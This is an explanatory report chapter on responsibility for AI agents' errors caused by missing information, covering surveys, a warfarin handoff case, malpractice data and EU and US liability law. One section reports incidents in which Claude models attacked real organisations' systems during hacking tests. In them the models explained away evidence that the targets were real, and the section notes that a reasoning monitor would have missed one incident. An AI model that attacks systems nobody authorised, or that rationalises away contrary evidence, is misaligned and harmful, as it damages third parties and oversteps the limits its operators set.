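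Companies with a "context layer", a shared and maintained description of their business data, reported such failures more than twice as often as those without one. VentureBeat attributes this to better detection, since a company that has written down its definitions can recognise an answer that breaks them. Another possible explanation is that companies built the layer because they already had more failures. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but if detection is the reason, a company that reports no failures may not be checking for them.

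A much larger survey suggests a different ranking of problems. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by the communications company Sinch of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, 74% of whom said their company had withdrawn an agent that dealt with customers. The main trigger was the exposure of customer data, followed by made-up answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong. Some of the made-up answers may have resulted from a missing fact, but a manager who saw only the answer would have had no reason to record that as the cause. Sinch also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells communication services to companies.

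Together, the surveys suggest that many managers believe missing or inconsistent information has caused at least one of their agents' errors. They do not show that it causes most failures, or that the missing information was usually something a person knew but had not recorded. A company could test this on its own agents by asking the staff involved in the last hundred failed tasks what the agent would have needed to know. For each task, it could note whether that fact was in a record the agent could have opened, known to someone the agent could have asked, or unknown to everyone at the time. It would also need to review a sample of tasks that seemed to go well in the same way, since some may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

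## Incidents, malpractice claims and law: who is held responsible

Once an organisation knows which fact its agent lacked, it still has to decide who should have supplied it and who should have noticed it was missing. Hospitals and courts have dealt with these questions for decades when people made the mistake, but for AI agents there are only a few published investigations and hardly any rulings.

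### A dose that one doctor had decided to skip

Kayser (2007), in *Crossed Coverage*, a commentary on AHRQ's PSNet site, discusses a hospital case that resembles the invented one. The patient, aged 27, had an artificial heart valve and took warfarin, a blood thinner. Doctors set the dose by the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and her target was 2 to 3. On her second day in hospital, her INR rose to 3.6. Her intern decided to skip that day's dose and wrote this clearly in the progress note. The hospital required a new order for every dose, so the intern did not write one.

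The evening nurse noticed there was no warfarin order but remembered from her handoff that the patient took the drug. She did not check the notes or the latest INR before paging the intern covering the night. That intern had received no spoken handoff, and the written one still listed warfarin because the first intern had not updated it. The covering intern told the nurse to give the usual 15 mg. The INR reached 5.6 the next day and later peaked at 7.7. Doctors gave vitamin K to counteract the drug, and the patient had only a minor nosebleed.

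The nurse noticed that an order was missing and asked about it before acting, as we would want an agent to do. The gap could have meant that the doctor had decided against the dose or had forgotten to order it. The person she asked was working from an out-of-date list, which led to the wrong dose, even though the right answer was in the chart.

Kayser finds fault with all three. The first intern should have updated the written handoff or given a better spoken one, the nurse should have read the progress note, and the covering intern should have checked the laboratory results. But Kayser thinks a better system would probably have prevented the error. One suggestion is to require an explicit order to withhold a dose. This would distinguish the two meanings of a blank, as Nutt and Razniewski proposed for databases. Kayser, a professor of clinical pharmacy, expects a round-the-clock warfarin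 service run by pharmacists to help most.

An agent in the nurse's place would have less excuse for not reading the notes, because it could read them in seconds. If the hospital had given an agent in the covering intern's place only the written handoff, the agent could not have learned of the decision without asking to see more.

### Instructions that were false

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The operator's instructions wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on which systems they could attack. The connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

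At first, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe what they read. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in line with a "blameless postmortem culture".

Anthropic revised this judgement in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had found a fourth incident and studied the first three in more depth. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But it now also faults the models for recklessness in pursuing the task and for biased reasoning, meaning they explained away evidence that the systems were real.

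The new judgement rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence in front of it:

- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that it was not, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
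- The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never checked. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

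Mythos 5 ignored signs it had already seen. Opus 4.7's case is closer to an unmarked gap, because its instructions did not specify which targets were allowed and it made a convenient assumption instead.

In these incidents, as in the warfarin case, several people or systems could each have prevented the harm alone, so it does not help to ask whose omission caused it. The harm would have been avoided if either the first intern had not made the mistake or the nurse had read the note. Fault therefore has to depend on what each could reasonably have been expected to do.

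Anthropic is also judging itself, since it both made the models and ran the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. The four incidents involved only seven runs, all from tests that instructed the models to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### What malpractice claims show

Malpractice claims offer many more cases, though in less detail. *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues, 2022) reviewed a random sample of American claims from 2001 to 2011 and found a communication failure in 49% of them. The failure was between members of staff in 47% of those cases, and between staff and the patient in the rest.

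Of the communication failures, 40% involved a failed handoff, and the reviewers judged that a handoff tool such as I-PASS could have prevented 77% of these. That works out to a failed handoff in about 20% of all claims, and one they judged preventable in about 15%. Contingency plans, diagnoses and the severity of the illness were most often miscommunicated.

Claims involving a communication failure cost $237,600 on average, compared with $154,100 for other claims. They were also less likely to be dropped, denied or dismissed (54%, compared with 67% of other claims).

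A more recent analysis, Tremont's *Financial Impact of Medical Miscommunication*, suggests where the extra cost comes from. Claims with communication failures had 39% higher odds of ending in a payment and cost an average of $79,000 to defend, $15,000 more than other claims. The average payment was almost the same ($420,000 compared with $418,000). Missing information therefore seems to make a claim harder to defend without making the injury more expensive.

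Tremont, who works for CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's doctors, reports communication failures in 40% of claims, up from 31% a decade earlier. The rise is hard to interpret. Humphrey and colleagues, using a database that CRICO ran, found such failures in 49% of older claims, so the figure must depend heavily on which claims reviewers include and what they count as a failure. *Communication failures contributing to patient injury in anaesthesia malpractice claims* (2021) counts communication that was incomplete, inaccurate, absent or late, which covers more than missing facts.

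The 77% is the least certain of these numbers. In 50 cases, two reviewers agreed 81% of the time on whether there had been a communication failure, compared with about 50% agreement expected by chance. To decide whether a tool would have averted the failure, they also had to imagine a handoff that never took place. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022), the senior researcher co-founded the institute that promotes I-PASS. The randomised trials of I-PASS found better handoffs but no clear reduction in harm, which is another reason to treat 77% as an upper estimate.

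Reviewers of claims also know that the patient came to harm, and this affects their judgement. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

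### What claims data select for

Patients file a claim only if they came to harm, suspected that their care was to blame, and thought a claim worth pursuing. Claims data therefore leave out omissions that a colleague caught in time and harm that nobody traced to an omission. The 49% is the share of claims that involved a communication failure, so it does not measure how often such failures lead to harm.

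The study of malpractice claims does not show that communication failures make harm more likely. To test this, researchers would need to look for failures in similar patients who did not make a claim, using the same definition. The Chicago study of ordinary handoffs cannot serve as the comparison because it defined failure differently. It found that the most important item failed to get across for 60% of patients, a higher failure rate than in the malpractice claims.

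AI agents will probably change which incidents lead to malpractice claims. Patients may never learn that an agent placed an order, so some will not know whom to suspect. But an agent's log can preserve the exact text the agent read, which makes an omission much easier to prove than an omission in a corridor conversation.

### The standard for a human receiver

Malpractice law in the United States varies by state, but a patient usually has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, that this caused the injury, and that damage resulted. Expert witnesses describe the standard. When a fact was missing, the case often depends on whether a competent colleague would have noticed something odd.

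*Delay in administering anticoagulant* (Pollock and Werth) describes a 75-year-old woman who entered a rehabilitation hospital after years on blood thinners. The drugs were missing from a list of her medicines, and the doctor did not prescribe anything to prevent a stroke. Even an expert hired by the defence thought the doctor should have questioned or documented the omission. The case was settled. Her history revealed the gap, so the doctor taking over her care could not simply rely on the list.

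CRICO's *Did the specialist change the treatment plan?* (2016) describes a family doctor who managed a woman's blood thinner and did not know that her cardiologist had stopped it. A decision that nobody passes on may leave no trace in the records of the doctor who should have been told, but that doctor may still have to explain what happened. MDDUS's *It's all in a good handover* (2024) is a British case study in which a hospital asks a junior doctor for a statement after a blood thinner is paused and a handover misses important information.

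A patient rarely has to choose between sender and receiver, because both may work for the same hospital. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, makes an employer liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. A hospital can also be at fault itself if it chose or supervised them badly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) discusses both kinds of liability for AI. The second is easier to apply to an AI agent, because the agent is not an employee and a court cannot find it negligent. The patient can instead argue that the hospital was careless to let software restart blood thinners from the chart alone.

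### European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that deploys it, but the duties relevant here apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its limits, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and ensure that any input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

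That wording does not mention completeness, whereas Article 10 requires providers' training data to be as complete as possible. A hospital could therefore argue that a chart with one missing sentence met its duty. A provider could close much of this loophole through the instructions, for example by stating that the agent may restart a blood thinner only if a nurse has signed a wound check within the past few hours. A hospital that ignored that instruction would breach Article 26 whatever the chart contained.

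None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The two new start dates in the table come from the trade association Leaseurope. An agent that orders drugs would probably count as a medical device, so the duties covering it would start on the later date.

| Rule | Applies from |
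|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | 9 December 2026 |

An injured patient can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, through national law, but not under the AI Act itself, which relies mainly on regulators and fines. From 9 December 2026, the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to compensate people for injuries but not for lost money. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, adds that consumers will be able to claim for lost data. So a patient who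 bled because an agent restarted a drug could claim under the directive, but a company whose agent ordered the wrong stock would have to rely on its contract.

The patient would still have to show that the agent was defective, which means less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is unsettled whether people are entitled to expect an agent to ask about a gap that leaves no sign. The chart is not a product under the directive, so ordinary negligence law still governs claims against a hospital for keeping poor records.

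A directive gives people claims against companies only once their country has passed a law to carry it out. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Januschewsky adds that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software.

The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not provide for compensation and the Product Liability Directive covers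 manufacturers, so a patient's claim that a hospital deployed an agent carelessly depends on each country's own law.

### Does an operator owe its agent a warning?

One legal rule seems to apply well to unmarked gaps. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 8.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires principals to deal fairly with their agents. This includes telling agents about risks of physical harm or financial loss in the work when the principal knows or should know about those risks and the agent does not.

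The rule puts the burden of disclosure on the party that has the knowledge. It covers what the principal should know as well as what it does know, so an operator could not escape responsibility by failing to think about what its staff take for granted. If the rule applied to the blood thinner case, the hospital would have had to mention the bleeding without being asked.

But the analogy fails on two points. First, Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because agency requires two consenting parties. Second, the duty protects the agent rather than outsiders. *General Contract Duties* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of an employee injured in a neighbourhood that she did not know was dangerous but her employer did. An AI agent cannot be injured, lose money or sue, and the person who needs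 protection is the patient. Section 8.15 therefore creates no such duty where the agent is an AI, though it is a good model for one that lawmakers or contracts could create.

Two other rules from the same body of law transfer better. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever its agents have learned that is material to their duties. The night nurse is a human agent of the hospital and knew about the bleeding, so the hospital would have a weak case if it claimed that it did not know, even though nobody on the day shift had heard.

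Under the Restatement, a human agent loses the authority to act when circumstances should make the agent conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Someone told to restart the drug who then saw fresh blood on the dressing could not use the instruction as a defence, but could if they had seen nothing unusual. Hospitals could apply the same test to software, although they would have to decide what a program "should conclude".

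A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) without relying on agency law. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying the ticket, but its answer linked to a page on the site that ruled this out for trips already taken. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded damages of about 650 Canadian dollars. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

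Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and this case was about a false statement to a customer, not an action based on an incomplete record. Still, it suggests that an organisation cannot avoid liability by blaming its own software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the general reason: outsiders could not trust agents at all if principals could keep the profits from their agents and refuse liability for the harm.

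### Four accounts of blame

Legal liability determines who must compensate the patient. A hospital also wants to know whom it can fairly criticise and what it should change, and the accounts below were developed mostly to answer those questions.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails. This protects the reputation of the machine and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot switched itself off and left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand. Elish warns about who is likely to get too much blame, but her account alone is not enough to decide who deserves it.

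Just culture, which hospitals adopted from aviation, separates three kinds of conduct. Managers console a person who made an honest slip, coach one who took a risk without recognising it, and discipline one who knowingly disregarded a serious danger. A common test is whether a similar colleague would have done the same in that situation. If so, the fault probably lies in the system. For an agent, the result depends on who counts as a similar colleague. If every model on the market overlooks a falling blood count, comparing the agent with other models would excuse the error, so the hospital should compare it with a competent clinician. Nobody can discipline a model, so either its maker has to correct it or the hospital has to limit what it may do.

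Many philosophers hold people responsible only for what they controlled and either knew or should have known. In the blood thinner case, different parties had the knowledge and the control. The nurse knew about the bleeding, the hospital controlled what the agent was allowed to do, and the maker shaped how the model reacts to evidence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. This seems fair, but it leaves open how much liability each should bear.

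The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the costs of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. An older test from an American case of 1947 is related. The judge, Learned Hand, considered it careless not to take a precaution if

B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the loss. This is the rule for asking, c < pqL, for a precaution that always works. With the numbers used earlier, the question is worth its cost, so by this reasoning a hospital that has its agent restart the drug without asking is careless. In medical cases, however, American courts usually follow professional custom rather than such a calculation.

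To find the cheapest prevention, one has to compare the options across many patients. In the earlier example, 970 of 1,000 charts did not mention bleeding, and 20 of those patients had bled. Suppose that it costs a nurse 1 unit to write the missing sentence, and also 1 unit to check a wound and sign for it, and that signed checks bring out 90% of the unrecorded bleeds:

| Precaution | How often it is needed | Total cost | Bleeds brought to light | Cost per bleed |
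|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse writes the missing sentence | 20 times | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| A nurse signs a wound check for every patient | 1,000 times | 1,000 | 18 | 56 |
| The agent asks whenever the chart is silent | 970 times | 4,850 | 12 | 404 |

All three precautions are worth taking if each bleed would otherwise lead to a loss of 1,000. The signed check is the cheapest one that somebody can reliably bring about, and only the hospital can introduce it, which is a reason for the hospital rather than the nurse to bear the cost. The nurse's sentence recording the bleed is by far the cheapest precaution, but the nurses in this example already know that they should record bleeds and forget 40% of the time, and a reprimand afterwards may not change that.

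### How people assign blame in an experiment

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues had ordinary people read about crashes in cars where a person and a machine shared control. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

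The second result fits Elish's warning. The participants judged brief stories about cars, and a hospital board with weeks to investigate might assign blame more fairly. Still, when a doctor and an agent both overlook something, the doctor is likely to get more than a fair share of the blame.

### Five versions of the blood thinner case

In each of these versions, the wound bled at night, the day doctor assigned the task in the morning, and the agent restarted the drug:

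- No sign. Nobody wrote down the bleed, and the chart looks normal.
- A sign ignored. Nobody wrote down the bleed, but the chart contains a falling blood count and an order for extra dressings.
- A result cut off. The nurse recorded the bleed, but the software passed on only the first part of her notes without indicating that there was more.
- A wrong answer. The agent asked the day doctor whether the wound had bled, and the doctor, who had not heard about it, said no.
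- A fact withheld. The patient works at the hospital, which has restricted access to her notes. The agent's search returned nothing, exactly as if there had been no notes.

The table applies the accounts to each version. It treats Elish's account as a warning and names the person most exposed to unfair blame.

| Version | Most exposed to unfair blame | Just culture | Control and knowledge | Cheapest reliable prevention |
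|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | The night nurse | An honest slip, so the hospital should change the routine | The hospital, which let the agent rely on the chart alone | The hospital: signed wound checks |
| A sign ignored | The doctor who was supposed to supervise the agent | A competent clinician would have stopped, so the agent needs correcting | The maker and the hospital | The maker: a review of recent results before the order |
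| A result cut off | The day doctor | The nurse did her job, and the system failed | Whoever wrote the connecting software | The same company: a count of the notes found and delivered |
| A wrong answer | The day doctor | An honest error, unless the doctor knowingly guessed | Divided, because the doctor controlled the answer but lacked the fact | The day doctor: "I don't know, ask the night nurse" |
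| A fact withheld | The day doctor | Depends on why somebody withheld it | Whoever set the restriction | The hospital: a "restricted" label that stops the order |

The accounts agree most clearly about the case in which the software cut off a result. The nurse recorded the bleed, the day doctor had no way to see the cut, and counting the notes would have taken almost no effort. The audit by Singh and colleagues repeatedly found the same kind of silent failure, so a developer of such software can hardly call it unforeseeable. The accounts still differ on whether the agent should have treated the result's length as a sign of a possible cut. The case is also one of the easier ones under the Product Liability Directive, which covers makers of defective components as well as makers of finished products.

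They also largely agree about cases in which the agent ignored a warning sign. Responsibility then shifts from the people who kept the record to the maker and the hospital that allowed the agent to order drugs without approval. Anthropic revised its assessment in the same direction once it had evidence that the models had discounted what they saw. If the hospital had named a doctor to approve the agent's orders, that doctor's share should depend on whether they had time to read the charts, since a doctor who approves 100 orders an hour cannot really supervise the agent.

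When there was no sign that the record was incomplete, the agent did nothing, under any of the accounts, that a careful clinician would have avoided. The accounts differ on the nurse. She knew about the bleed and could have recorded it, so she bears some responsibility under the test of control and knowledge, whereas the just culture approach is to console her. This difference matters less than it seems, because she had no reason to think that software would act on the chart without anyone to ask. The hospital made that change, which left the chart as the only way for whoever placed the order to learn about the bleed.

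The accounts disagree most about the wrong answer. The day doctor could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else, with a few words. But the log will contain a clear question and a clear "no" from a named person, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. The covering intern in the warfarin case was in much the same position, and Kayser criticised the intern for not checking the laboratory results. That seems fair, because the results were a few steps away and the intern was ordering a dangerous drug. It would be less fair to criticise a day doctor who had no record to check. The agent also chose whom to ask, and its maker or the hospital could have made it ask the night nurse, or at least ask the doctor, "Were you there, or has someone told you?"

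Responsibility for the withheld fact depends largely on why it was withheld. A hospital may be right to hide an employee's notes from her colleagues, but whoever restricts a record becomes responsible for making sure that nobody acts as if it were empty. A message that an authorised person must approve the order would have protected both her privacy and her health. If the surgeon had instead kept the bleed out of the chart to hide a complication, the surgeon would bear most of the blame under all the accounts, having had the knowledge and the control and disregarded an obvious danger.

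The injured patient does not have to wait for the hospital to settle these differences. In most versions, she could claim against the hospital for its staff's carelessness or for how it used the agent, and the hospital could then try to recover money from the maker or the software company. If nobody was careless and the product was not defective, she might recover nothing.

### What an investigator would need to see

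Anyone looking into the restarted drug would at first see the same facts in all five versions: an order, a bleeding patient, and an agent that reported no reason to withhold the dose. Different logs distinguish them:

| Version | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| No sign | The chart as it stood when the agent placed the order, a list of the entries it opened, and interviews with the night staff |
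| A sign ignored | The exact text that reached the model before the order, with times |
| A result cut off | The database's full response, next to the shortened text that the model received |
| A wrong answer | The question word for word, who answered it and when, and what that person could see |
| A fact withheld | The access rules in force, who set them, and whether the search reported a refusal or returned an empty list |

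The investigator needs a copy of the chart as it stood at the time of the order, because somebody may add the bleed afterwards. Even complete logs cannot show a bleed that nobody recorded, so the investigator also has to interview people soon, while they remember the night. Their accounts may conflict. In The Doctors Company's *Case Summary*, a doctor claimed that a nurse had never passed on a patient's extremely high blood pressure readings. An exchange with an agent at least leaves a written record, provided somebody keeps it.

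The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the text it received. Anthropic conceded that its claims in July about what the models believed were too strong, given that they were based on what the models had written. It also found in testing that a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. An investigator who reads that an agent "found no sign of bleeding" should check which records the agent opened.

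Deployers can delete logs before anyone asks for them. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital that deleted its logs after the minimum period could lose the only proof that the software had cut off the nurse's note. The manufacturer has a reason to keep its own copies, because a court may presume that its product was defective if it fails to disclose relevant evidence.
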